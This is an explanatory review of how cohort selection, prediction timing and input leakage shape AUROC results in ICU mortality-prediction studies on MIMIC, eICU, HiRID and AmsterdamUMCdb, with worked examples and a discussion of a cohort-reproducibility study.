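# Comparing deep-learning clinical prediction results on MIMIC and other shared intensive-care databases: cohorts, AUROC and leakage

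## The databases, the prediction tasks and the AUROC

Clinical prediction models use data that staff and monitors have already recorded to estimate how likely a patient is to die, develop a complication or need a long hospital stay. Intensive care units (ICUs) suit this work because their patients are very ill and constantly monitored. Hospitals rarely share such records with outsiders, so much of the research on deep learning in intensive care uses a few databases that hospitals have de-identified and shared. Studies usually summarize their results with one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Two studies that predict death from the same database can report AUROCs that are not comparable, because they included different patients, made predictions at different hours or used different inputs. Papers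 often describe these choices so unclearly that researchers who tried to rebuild the patient groups of earlier mortality studies frequently failed.

### The shared databases

The best-known shared intensive-care databases are the MIMIC databases (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) build from the records of one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-II Clinical Database* (Saeed, Villarroel and colleagues, 2011) released ICU records from 2001 to 2007, and *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) extended the period to 2012. The current database, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022 and also includes the emergency department. Only 65,366 of its 364,627 patients ever entered an ICU, so the total is misleading for anyone interested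 in intensive care. MIMIC-IV had 73,181 ICU stays in version 2.2 and now has 94,458, so "trained on MIMIC-IV" does not identify a dataset without the version number.

The Boston databases also share patients. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV contain the same admissions for 2008 to 2012, but the MIT team gave everyone new identification numbers in MIMIC-IV, so nobody can match patients between the two. A researcher who trains a model on all of MIMIC-III and tests it on MIMIC-IV therefore tests it partly on patients from the training data. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022) avoids this overlap by keeping only the early years of MIMIC-III and dropping a further 6,636 people who turned up again in the MIMIC-IV period. Those people had survived their first stay, so removing them makes the subset's death rate too high.

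The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers 208 hospitals, far more than MIMIC. Its data come from an archive kept by Philips Healthcare, which runs a telehealth service through which remote staff monitor ICU patients. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, drew a sample from that archive in proportion to each hospital's share of first ICU stays, then added every later stay of the sampled patients. The Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data does not use the Philips service, so the two databases are independent. Recording in eICU is uneven because data reached the archive only from units with the right software interface. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, warn that without an interface, measurements are missing even if staff made them. Only 152 of the 208 hospitals have any drug infusions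 on file.

The other two commonly used databases are European. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) presents records from the university hospital in Bern, with most bedside signals recorded every two minutes, compared with roughly once an hour in MIMIC-III. *AmsterdamUMCdb v1.0.2* (2020), an entry in the European research data catalogue B2FIND, describes the first freely accessible intensive care database from the European Union. *AmsterdamUMCdb* (Elbers, 2026) presents a much larger successor named Van Gogh, which the hospital first opened at a datathon. The final version is due in 2026.

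The makers of the databases give these sizes:

| Database and version | Source | Years | Patients in ICU | ICU stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II 2.6 | one hospital, Boston | 2001–2007 | 32,536 | 40,426 |
| MIMIC-III 1.4 | the same hospital | 2001–2012 | over 40,000 | over 60,000 |
| MIMIC-IV 3.1 | the same hospital | 2008–2022 | 65,366 | 94,458 |
| eICU 2.0 | 208 hospitals, USA | 2014–2015 | 139,367 | 200,859 |
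| HiRID 1.1.1 | one hospital, Bern | 2008–2016 | unknown | almost 34,000 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb 1.0.2 | one hospital, Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | 20,109 | 23,106 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb Van Gogh | Amsterdam UMC | 2003–2023 | about 65,000 | about 78,000 |

The MIMIC-II counts include newborns and come from PhysioNet, the website that distributes the MIMIC, eICU and HiRID files. PhysioNet also hosts MIMIC-BR, which contains data from Brazilian patients, so a database with "MIMIC" in its name does not necessarily come from the same hospital as MIMIC-II.

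Researchers must meet certain conditions before they can download these "freely accessible" databases. For MIMIC and eICU, they register with PhysioNet, complete a course on research with human participants and sign a data use agreement. The Bern team also reviews each research question before it grants access to HiRID, and the Amsterdam team asks for the signature of a practising intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care.

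### How the records nest

A patient may have several hospital admissions, an admission may include several ICU stays, and each stay produces a long series of timed measurements. MIMIC-IV has separate identifiers for patients, hospital admissions and ICU stays, and so does eICU under other names. HiRID has identifiers only for ICU admissions. Faltys and colleagues gave each one a new patient number, so a person admitted twice appears as two people. The table therefore has no patient count for Bern.

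MIMIC-II and MIMIC-IV define an ICU stay differently. In MIMIC-IV, a stay is an unbroken run of transfers within ICU wards. Moving between ICU beds does not end it, but a patient who leaves for a planned operation and then returns has two stays, and Johnson and colleagues leave it to each investigator to decide whether to join them. In MIMIC-II, Saeed and colleagues counted stays separately only if they were more than 24 hours apart. The same time in hospital could therefore count as one ICU stay in MIMIC-II and two in MIMIC-IV.

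Most measurements are stored as a row with the patient, the stay, a code for the item, a time and a value, such as a heart rate of 112 at 14:00. A second table lists what the codes mean. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, compiled more than 31 million of these rows from 42,276 stays in MIMIC-III, an average of over 700 per stay.

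Vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure come from the bedside system, which covers only the ICU stay, according to MIT's MIMIC-IV documentation. Laboratory values come from the hospital's own system and span the whole admission, so a patient's blood tests may start days before the ICU stay. Drug orders and drug administrations are recorded separately, since an order does not prove that the patient received the drug. Free-text notes exist for MIMIC, but the makers of eICU and HiRID removed them to protect privacy. Trained coders read the signed notes and then assign each admission billing codes for diagnoses from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), so a code for pneumonia links the disease to the admission but not to a day or hour.

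MIMIC's creators shift all the dates in each patient's record by the same random amount, which preserves the intervals within a record but not the order between patients. MIMIC-IV restores a little of that order by assigning each patient to a range of three calendar years.

### The prediction tasks

Death is the most common prediction target. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) compares fourteen earlier benchmarks, which are published tasks with shared code. Nine include death, six include length of stay and two include readmission. None includes sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection) or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function), although both have a large literature, and van de Water and colleagues added them. The remaining common task is phenotyping, the prediction of diagnosis groups. Harutyunyan and colleagues sorted billing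 codes into 25 groups and trained models to predict which of them apply to a stay.

The AUROC needs an outcome that either happens or does not, so some tasks, such as predicting length of stay in days, do not produce one directly. Harutyunyan and colleagues converted their model's forecasts into the probability of a stay longer than a week and reported an AUROC of 0.84 at 24 hours after admission.

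Tasks also differ in when the model makes its predictions. Van de Water and colleagues predict sepsis and kidney injury every hour, but death only once, at the end of the first day. Three terms define the timing of any task. The observation window is the period whose data the model may use, which for their death task is hours 0 to 24. The prediction time is the moment at which the model makes its prediction, here hour 24. The gap is the time between the end of the window and the first moment at which the outcome counts. Van de Water and colleagues keep only stays of at least 30 hours, so their gap is six hours, and a patient who dies in hour 26 is excluded. They argue that without a gap, a model gets credit for patients who were already dead or about to die when it made its prediction.

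Four families of model are common. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, process the record hour by hour and carry a running summary forward. Transformers process all the hours together and learn how much weight each should have in interpreting the others. Logistic regression and gradient boosting need one row of fixed length per patient, so researchers usually first summarize the hourly data as minima, maxima, means and counts. Missing values are a problem for the networks too. Khaled, Sabir and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health*, point to GRU-D, a recurrent network that takes a marker for each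 missing value as input and gradually reduces the influence of old measurements.

### The AUROC by hand

The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. Take five patients. The two who died had scores of 0.80 and 0.40, and the three who survived had 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. Pairing each death with each survivor makes six pairs. The patient with 0.80 outranks all three survivors. The patient with 0.40 outranks the survivors with 0.30 and 0.10 but falls below the one with 0.55. Five pairs out of six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In general, with $n_1$ patients who had the outcome (scores $s_i$) and $n_0$ who did not (scores $s_j$),

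$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i=s_j)\right]$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so that a tie counts half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a coin toss about 0.5.

The AUROC is named for the area under a curve that plots the share of deaths above the alarm threshold against the share of survivors above it as the threshold falls. For these five patients, the curve stays at 1/2 until a third of the survivors are above the threshold, then rises to 1. The area under it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, which is again 5/6.

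The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83, though the predicted risk for a dying patient is now 4%. Calibration is a separate property that measures how well predicted risks match what happens. When Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted predicted against observed mortality, their LSTM networks were reasonably well calibrated, while logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk. The AUROC also doesn't show which patients a model ranks badly. The best of their single-task mortality models did worse among patients with longer stays.

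A model with a high AUROC can still give late warnings or miss deaths. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a model to predict every hour whether a patient would die within the next 24 hours, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91. They plotted its predictions for 100 patients who had died. In many cases the predicted risk rose days before death, but in many others it rose only in the last few hours, and for a few patients it was still low in the final hour.

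### From raw tables to a score

In *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset*, Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani (2019) trained a network to predict death in hospital. They describe their work in enough detail to follow it from the raw tables to the final score, and another team could reasonably have made a different decision at each step.

Of the 139,367 patients in eICU, 73,718 were adults with at least 15 records, and 8.4% of these died in hospital. The mortality task also required a known discharge status and a stay of at least 48 hours, which left a cohort of 30,680. This cohort therefore excludes anyone who died or went home in the first two days.

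Next they varied the prediction time, using observation windows of 24 and 48 hours. With the 48-hour window, the model predicts at hour 48, and there is no gap before deaths can count. With the 24-hour window, it predicts at hour 24, but the cohort includes only patients who stayed for 48 hours, so the exclusion rule creates a 24-hour gap in which no death can count. A doctor could not apply that rule at hour 24, because nobody knows yet which patients will still be there at hour 48.

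They used 20 variables as inputs, taking the last value in each hour and filling in missing vital signs with normal values. Thirteen of the variables are numerical, such as heart rate and age, and seven are categorical, including the admission diagnosis and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness. With a 24-hour window, the AUROC was 0.766 for the numerical variables alone, 0.782 for the categorical variables alone and 0.837 for all 20 together. Their network was bidirectional, meaning that it processes the record both forwards and backwards. This is harmless when the network makes a single prediction at the end of the window. But they also used this design to predict every hour whether a patient would die within 24 hours, and as they describe it, the score for hour 10 uses data from hour 11 onwards.

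The outcome, or label, was death before hospital discharge. The larger cohort had 6,167 such deaths, 4,575 of them in the ICU. A study of ICU mortality, such as the one by van de Water and colleagues, would count the other quarter as survivors.

They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and rotating until each part had served as the test set. One eICU patient can have several stays, so splitting by stay could put the same person in both the training and test data.

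The main metric was the AUROC, which was 0.837 (95% confidence interval 0.831 to 0.844). Sheikhalishahi and colleagues also reported that a threshold that catches 90% of the deaths raises a false alarm for about 47% of the survivors. The usefulness of that threshold depends on how many patients die. If 8% die, roughly one flagged patient in seven will die; if 30% die, nearly half will, and the AUROC is the same in both cases. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues give the share of flagged patients who die as 66%, which is possible only if about half of all the patients died. They had copied records of the rarer outcome until the two groups were equal in size, which may explain the figure.

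The baselines are simpler models used to measure how much the complicated one adds. APACHE, a scoring system hospitals already use to estimate the risk of death from the first day's data, reached an AUROC of 0.773. Logistic regression reached 0.800 and a plain one-layer neural network 0.825, so the recurrent network scored well above APACHE but only slightly above the plain network. Logistic regression rose to 0.823 with 48 hours of data instead of 24, a gain about twice as large as the step from the plain network to the recurrent one. Van de Water and colleagues ran one set of models on several ICU databases and also found that the choice of database, cohort definition and preprocessing often changed the results more than the type of model did.

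## Choosing the patients

Every study selects its cohort by applying exclusion rules to all the records in a database. Most studies keep only adults, one stay per patient and stays above some minimum length, and many also drop patients with too little data. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, collected the rules of 28 studies that predict death from MIMIC data and found that each study had its own. These rules affect the share of easy cases in the cohort, and a larger share raises the AUROC even if the model stays the same.

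### How the mix of patients moves the AUROC

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 on a cohort of 100 patients who died and 900 who survived. Pairing each death with each survivor gives 90,000 pairs, of which the model ranks 76,500 correctly. Now add 900 low-risk survivors, such as people who spent a night in the ICU after a planned operation, and suppose the model ranks each of them below 97% of the patients who died. They add another 90,000 pairs, of which the model ranks 87,300 correctly. The same model now has an AUROC of 163,800 / 180,000 = 0.91.

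The two groups of survivors count equally here only because they are the same size. In general, if the deaths score an AUROC of $A_a$ against $n_a$ survivors and $A_b$ against $n_b$ others, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}}=\frac{n_a A_a+n_b A_b}{n_a+n_b}$$

With 300 extra survivors instead of 900, the AUROC would be 0.88. Plainly dying patients also raise the AUROC, because almost any model ranks their risk above that of the survivors. The AUROC is therefore high when a cohort has many patients at both extremes of risk and low when most lie in between. The death rate doesn't show which kind of cohort it is, because easily predicted survivors lower it and easily predicted deaths raise it, while both raise the AUROC.

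A rise of 0.06 is large for this field. In the eICU study by Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, the recurrent network beat a plain one by only 0.012.

### The usual rules and what they remove

A researcher must first decide whether each row of data represents a patient, a hospital admission or an ICU stay. MIT warns authors that it is easy to confuse an ICU admission with a hospital admission. The two give very different populations. *COMBIO* (2026), a search for simple risk formulas based on routine blood tests, starts from 434,542 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV with a mortality of 2.4%. In the 42,276 ICU stays of Harutyunyan and colleagues, mortality was 10.6%. The choice also affects the label. If a patient returns to the ICU during the same admission and dies there, a label for death in hospital marks both stays as deaths, including the one the patient survived. Harutyunyan and colleagues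 avoided this by dropping every admission with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units.

**Age.** In MIMIC-III, an age limit mostly removes newborns. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (Purushotham, Meng and colleagues, 2017) started with 46,283 first admissions and kept 38,425 after excluding patients aged 15 or under. The database has no older children, so a cutoff of 15 or 18 makes little difference. Having no age limit would matter, because it would add thousands of newborns, whose pulse and blood pressure are very different from an adult's and most of whom presumably survive.

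Small differences in wording still change who counts as an adult. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) applies the limit to the patient's age in the "anchor year", the reference year that MIMIC-IV assigns to each patient, so someone who was 17 in that year and 19 on entering the ICU is excluded. Some studies also set an upper limit. In *Organ-Agents* (2025), which simulates patients with language models, the limits of 18 and 90 years together removed 2,660 of 50,920 ICU patients. Age is a useful predictor: in Purushotham and colleagues' cohort, the median age was 74 among those who died and 65 among survivors. Excluding the oldest patients therefore probably lowers the AUROC a little.

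**First stay or all stays.** Keeping one ICU stay per patient removes almost a third of the stays in MIMIC-IV. Purushotham and colleagues did this to stop information about a patient from leaking between rows. But anyone with a second admission survived the first, so the cohort records these patients as survivors and omits their later outcomes. Returning patients are often chronically ill and hard to rank, so removing their later stays probably raises the AUROC, though I can only guess by how much.

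The rule also has several versions. *The Loss or the Architecture?* picks one admission per patient at random. A patient who dies on the fourth admission counts as a survivor under the first-stay rule but has a one-in-four chance of counting as a death under the random rule. For eICU, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) selects one hospital admission per patient and then the earliest ICU stay within it. eICU has no absolute dates, so "first" is partly a guess. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, sorted each patient's stays by discharge year and two identifiers, which the database's documentation recommends as the closest proxy for time order. The rule can't be applied to HiRID because nobody can link a patient's stays there, although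 *SurvBench* (2025), a shared preprocessing pipeline, treats it as having one stay per patient.

The minimum length of stay is usually the rule that removes the most patients. Johnson and colleagues dropped stays under 4 hours, such as those for surgical preparation, because they considered them useless for prediction. *SurvBench* sets the minimum at 24 hours for MIMIC-IV, on the grounds that shorter stays often represent transfers or administrative artefacts. In *Organ-Agents*, a 24-hour minimum removed 9,972 patients and left 38,288.

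Uddin and colleagues required an ICU stay of at least 48 hours and reported all their exclusions. They started with the first ICU stays of 65,366 adults in MIMIC-IV. Of these, 31,292 left the ICU within 48 hours and survived to go home, 1,994 died in the ICU within 48 hours, 926 left the ICU early and died later in hospital, and 12 had missing data. That left 31,142 stays, with a mortality of 13.4%. The rule removed more than half of the survivors and about 41% of the deaths. The outcomes of most patients who left early and many who died early were presumably easy to predict, so a long minimum stay should lower the AUROC.

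*Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes* (2026) predicts whether removing a ventilated patient's breathing tube will fail. When the researchers raised the minimum time on the ventilator from 1 hour to 24, the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.752. Age over 60 and acute respiratory failure were among the top predictors only in the 24-hour cohort, so the fall may reflect a model that relies on different predictors as well as patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. Smaller changes to the selection rules can also matter, such as the 30-hour minimum that van de Water and colleagues set for a prediction at hour 24.

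The order of the rules also matters. Uddin and colleagues took each patient's first stay and then required it to last 48 hours, which excluded patients with a short first stay and a long second one. Applying the 48-hour rule first would have kept those patients, with their second stays. Both cohorts fit the description "first ICU stays of at least 48 hours".

The last selection step in Purushotham and colleagues' benchmark left 35,627 admissions, which they describe as those where the patient "died 24 hours after the first admission". This wording is wrong, since only 3,738 of these patients died in hospital. The step probably removed people who died or left within a day, but the description leaves this unclear.

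Staff order more tests for patients they worry about, so a rule that requires certain measurements tends to select sicker patients. The main comparison in *COMBIO* required albumin and several other blood tests, and mortality was 6.5% among the 28,988 test-set admissions that had them, against 2.4% overall. Such a rule could lower the AUROC by removing healthy patients, who are easy to rank, or raise it by giving the model fuller data on the patients who remain. *COMBIO* has a second formula that needs fewer tests and reaches an AUROC of 0.786 on 119,435 admissions. Because both the formula and the patients changed, comparing the two results doesn't show how requiring more tests affects the AUROC.

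In *Organ-Agents*, missing data accounted for 11,853 of the 22,543 exclusions from the validation cohort, far more than any other rule, and 22,689 patients remained. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) excludes patients with fewer than 15 records, as Sheikhalishahi and colleagues did. It also excludes admissions with contradictory discharge labels, such as a patient recorded as dying in the ICU but leaving the hospital alive.

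Requiring clinical notes can shrink a standard benchmark. The final version of Harutyunyan and colleagues' mortality task has 21,139 stays of at least 48 hours. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, combined vital signs with notes and kept only stays with at least one note in the first 48 hours. This left 10,978 stays for training, 2,435 for validation and 2,448 for testing. The total of 15,861 is a quarter smaller than the benchmark, and the excluded stays include 528 whose notes were missing or would not load.

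Bakumenko and colleagues took the rule from *Using Clinical Notes with Time Series Data for ICU Management* (2019), which reports 11,579 patients for the same task and states that its results are not directly comparable with the benchmark's. Some of the difference between 11,579 and 15,861 may come from counting patients in one and stays in the other. Bakumenko and colleagues' smaller cohort does not seem to have changed the score much. Their network for vital signs alone reached 0.855, compared with 0.854 for Harutyunyan and colleagues' network, although the two networks differ.

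Mortality varies widely between the Boston hospital's ICUs. In Purushotham and colleagues' cohort, 14.4% of patients in the medical ICU died in hospital, but only 3.4% of those in the cardiac surgery recovery unit, where many patients arrive after a planned operation. That unit held a fifth of the cohort. A study of the medical ICU alone excludes its survivors, who are easy to predict, and will tend to have a lower AUROC. Johnson and colleagues point out that "medical ICU" can mean either the unit where the patient's bed is or the medical team in charge, and the two don't match for some patients.

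**Organ donors and records without a patient.** When a dead patient becomes an organ donor, the hospital may open a new account that looks like a readmission. Johnson and colleagues removed these accounts, along with stays that had no charted observations, no heart rate or no complete admission and discharge times. The patient in a donor account is already dead, so if the label counts the account as a death, any model with access to the vital signs should predict it easily. There are probably too few of these accounts to change the AUROC much. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists other false admissions in hospital data, including test patients for new software, "ghost" admissions from a change of system, and the same admission under two identifiers.

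### Rules that depend on the future

Some rules select patients using information that is not yet available when the model makes its prediction. For example, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues combined a minimum stay of 48 hours with predictions at hour 24. The same minimum is fair for a prediction at hour 48. Uddin and colleagues predict at that hour and state that their model is intended for patients still in the ICU 48 hours after their first ICU admission, not for anyone who died or left earlier.

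Albu and colleagues say researchers should never include or exclude patients based on data from after the prediction. For a study of heart patients, they advise defining the group by the reason for admission or by diagnosis codes from earlier admissions, or starting predictions only when the patient reaches the cardiology ward. Diagnosis codes from the current admission are recorded too late to be used for this.

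Many of the studies that Johnson and colleagues examined selected patients using information that would not be available at the time of prediction. Celi and colleagues (2012) used a billing code to select patients with acute kidney injury. Luo and Rumshisky (2016) required a discharge summary, which doctors write when the patient leaves. Calvert and colleagues (2016) excluded ICU stays longer than 500 hours, and Hug and Szolovits (2009) excluded patients who eventually became brain-dead. Harutyunyan and colleagues' benchmark has a milder form of the same problem. It keeps only admissions with a single ICU stay, but at hour 48 nobody knows which patients will return to the ICU. Rules for dating the onset of sepsis can also exclude patients because of later events.

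The prediction time can determine whether a rule for choosing patients is legitimate. Excluding patients who die in hospital is right for a model that runs at discharge and predicts later death, but not for one that runs at admission. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) used MIMIC data to predict death after discharge and found that including patients who had died in hospital artificially improved the results, because their deaths were very easy to predict.

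A research team at an urban hospital measured the harm of selecting patients by their outcome. They wanted to identify people in the last year of life early enough for palliative care, and built two cohorts from 98,946 admissions between 2013 and 2016. For one, they worked backwards from each patient's death or last visit to choose a single moment of prediction and required a year of earlier history, which left 23,579 admissions. For the other, they worked forwards from each admission and kept 92,148. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on each cohort.

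In cross-validation the backward and forward designs had almost equal AUROCs, 0.899 and 0.904. The team then tested both models on the same 17,868 admissions from 2017, chosen to resemble the patients a hospital would see. The backward model's AUROC was 0.832 and the forward model's was 0.883. Cross-validation had therefore overstated the backward model's AUROC on these patients by about 0.07.

The forward model also had almost four times as many training admissions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from realistic patients and how much from more data. The 2017 cohort was selected using future information too, because it left out patients whom the hospital had lost track of within a year, 11,514 of the 29,382 admissions.

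Intensive care studies have used the backward design too. Calvert and colleagues' models used five hours of data starting 17 hours before the patient left the ICU or died, a starting point that can be identified only after the stay has ended.

### Rebuilding the published cohorts

Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether a paper's description of its patients is enough to find the same patients again. They identified 328 studies that used MIMIC, 27 of which had developed a mortality model, and found nine more in reference lists. They dropped six that relied on waveform recordings or gave no AUROC, and two whose criteria were too complex to reproduce. The remaining 28 studies contained 38 experiments, which differed in patients, observation window or definition of death.

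"Reproducibility in critical care: a mortality prediction case study" recreated the patient groups of published studies in MIMIC-III. For each experiment, it applied its own basic exclusions and then the original study's stated rules. It sometimes added a rule that a study seemed to imply, most often a minimum time in the ICU. It then trained a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model on simple inputs, such as the first, last, lowest and highest heart rate. It kept all of a patient's stays in the same cross-validation fold and tuned neither model.

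In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one, and usually larger. The biggest gap was 11,767 patients, for a 2015 study by Ghassemi and colleagues. The study reported 10,202 patients, and the rebuilt cohort had 21,969. Seven experiments matched exactly, but four of these used a set of 4,000 patients from the PhysioNet 2012 Challenge, a public competition, and the other three used a random sample of fixed size.

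A rebuilt cohort can be close in size to the published one but have a very different death rate. Johnson and colleagues describe Hug and Szolovits's cohort as one of the most faithfully reproduced, since a doctoral thesis sets out its rules in full. Their rebuilt cohort had 10,696 patients, compared with 10,066 in the original. But 17.0% of the original cohort had died within 30 days of leaving the ICU, compared with 6.4% of the rebuilt one.

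Papers often did not report the minimum stay, the age limit or how they handled readmissions. Only 3 of the 28 studies published their code, which Johnson and colleagues consider the simplest way to make a cohort reproducible.

Their other finding is about the models. The logistic regression matched or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. They concluded that the extraction of the data matters a great deal and that descriptions of modelling often overshadow it. They also acknowledged that the difficulty of rebuilding the cohorts confounds the comparison. How serious that is becomes clearer from individual experiments:

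| Experiment | Patients, published / rebuilt | Deaths, published / rebuilt | Published AUROC | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghassemi 2015, death in hospital | 10,202 / 21,969 | not given / 13.5% | 0.812 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Luo and Rumshisky 2016, death within 30 days of discharge | 18,412 / 27,747 | 3.4% / 17.1% | 0.860 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Hug and Szolovits 2009, death within 30 days of leaving the ICU | 10,066 / 10,696 | 17.0% / 6.4% | 0.879 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
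| Harutyunyan 2017, death in hospital | 42,276 / 45,493 | not given / 10.5% | 0.863 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Che 2016, Challenge patients, death in hospital | 4,000 / 4,000 | 13.9% / 14.4% | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.846 |

The Luo and Rumshisky row probably reflects an unstated rule. Johnson and colleagues suspect that several studies of death after discharge excluded patients who died in hospital and thought this too obvious to mention. The rebuilt cohort has five times the death rate of the original, and the extra deaths are the ones that *Paging Dr. GPT* found easy to predict, so the simple models had an easier task there.

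In the Harutyunyan row, the rebuilt cohort has 45,493 stays, more than twice the 21,139 in the benchmark's mortality task. That task only includes stays of at least 48 hours, a rule stated in the final version of the paper but not in the 2017 text, and 13.2% of its stays ended in death. The row's other figure, 42,276, is the size of the benchmark before the 48-hour rule is applied. The rebuilt cohort must therefore include thousands of stays shorter than 48 hours. If the published score of 0.863 comes from the 48-hour cohort, as the final rules suggest, the two scores are for different tasks.

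The formula for added survivors gives a rough estimate of the effect. The minimum stay removes about 19,400 survivors from the benchmark and keeps about 18,300. If each removed survivor ranked below 97% of the deaths, as in the worked example, putting them back would raise an AUROC of 0.863 to about 0.92, close to the 0.929 of the logistic regression. The 97% is an assumption, and the calculation ignores the early deaths, which probably raise the score further because the last heart rate in the window of a patient who died at hour 20 was recorded just before death.

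Three experiments from a 2015 study by Caballero Barajas and Akella show a similar pattern. As the observation window grew from 24 to 48 to 72 hours, the published AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.799 to 0.739, while the AUROC of the rebuilt gradient boosting model rose from 0.906 to 0.923 to 0.931. The cohort had no stated minimum stay. A longer window contains more information but also extends past the end of more stays.

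The PhysioNet Challenge experiments provide the fairest test because all four used the same 4,000 patients. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.827 and beat one of the four published results. Gradient boosting reached 0.846 and beat three, one of them by only 0.0004. Untuned gradient boosting was therefore competitive with published methods, but the success of logistic regression in the full set was largely due to easier cohorts. Four experiments is a small sample, and many of the 28 studies predicted death only to check a method, which also makes their scores easy to beat. The evidence that written descriptions are not enough to rebuild a cohort is much stronger, because it comes from measuring differences between cohorts directly.

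Open code has become more common since then. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, a scoping review of 86 studies that combine several kinds of data, found public code for 34 of them (40%), compared with 11% in Johnson and colleagues' sample. The two samples cover different kinds of study, so the comparison is rough.

Researchers still run into undocumented cohorts. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports lower scores for predicting death than similar studies, and says differences in preprocessing and in task and cohort definitions may be the reason. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), a model that learns from whole patient records, was compared in a better way. Its developers ran an older pretrained model, CLMBR, on their own data and scored both models on only the stays that CLMBR covers. Clin-JEPA's AUROC was higher by 0.047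 on hourly warnings and by 0.060 and 0.035 on two sets of predictions per stay. Without the restriction, the leads were 0.045, 0.063 and 0.030, so the difference in patients hardly mattered in this case. The developers could not do the same for a rival, ICareFM, because its public repository has no model or training code and its cohort construction is undocumented. They declined to compare its published scores with their own.

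## Fixing the prediction time and checking the inputs

After choosing the patients, researchers must decide what information the model may use about each one. Input leakage is the use of information that would not exist or be known at the prediction time. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal it, because the test patients' records contain the same kind of future information as the training patients' records. The AUROC rises on both sets, and the problem appears only when a hospital runs the model on patients whose stays are still in progress.

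To find leakage, researchers set an exact prediction time ("24 hours after ICU admission" rather than "early in the stay"), list every input, find out when each value entered the hospital's record, and drop any that arrived after the prediction time. Finding the entry times takes the most work because a database may hold several times for one value. The obvious one is usually when staff made the measurement, which can be hours before a computer could have read it.

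### Charted time and stored time

MIMIC-IV records two times for each heart rate. The charted time is usually the closest estimate of when the measurement was taken, according to MIMIC's *The chartevents table*, and the stored time is when someone entered the value. MIT traces the charted time to paper charts, which nurses divided into hourly blocks, so a pulse taken at 04:23 often still appears under 04:00. In MIT's example, staff chart a heart rate at 04:00 and validate it at 04:40. Occasionally the stored time comes first, as when a nurse assesses a patient's consciousness at 03:50 and charts the score for 04:00.

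Laboratory results become available some time after staff take the sample. According to MIMIC's documentation of the *labevents* table, the charted time is usually when staff took the sample, and the stored time is when they could read the result. MIMIC-III has only the sample time, so anyone using it has to assume a delay. MIT puts the wait at 4 to 12 hours. If the assumed delay is 12 hours, a model that predicts at hour 24 can use only samples taken by hour 12.

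Albu and colleagues describe similar lags in hospital records generally. A nurse might enter a wound check at 10:13 and record its time as 08:20, or finish a round at 11:31 and let the software fill in 08:00, the start of the shift, for every task. A column full of exact hours may therefore contain planned times rather than actual ones.

The table below follows an invented patient who enters the ICU at 04:30 on a Monday, leaves it on Thursday and goes home on Saturday. At hour 24, 04:30 on Tuesday, the model predicts whether the patient will die in hospital.

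| Input | Time given in the database | When the value reached the record | Usable at 04:30 on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | charted Tuesday 03:00 | Tuesday 03:20 | yes |
| Heart rate | charted Tuesday 04:00 | Tuesday 04:40 | no |
| Laboratory result | sample taken Monday 20:00 | Tuesday 01:15 | yes |
| Laboratory result | sample taken Tuesday 01:00 | Tuesday 06:10 | no |
| Billing code for pneumonia | none | after discharge | no |
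| Procedure code for a catheter | Monday, no time of day | end of the hospital stay | no |
| Discharge summary | Saturday | Saturday or later | no |
| Length of ICU stay | entry and exit times | Thursday | no |

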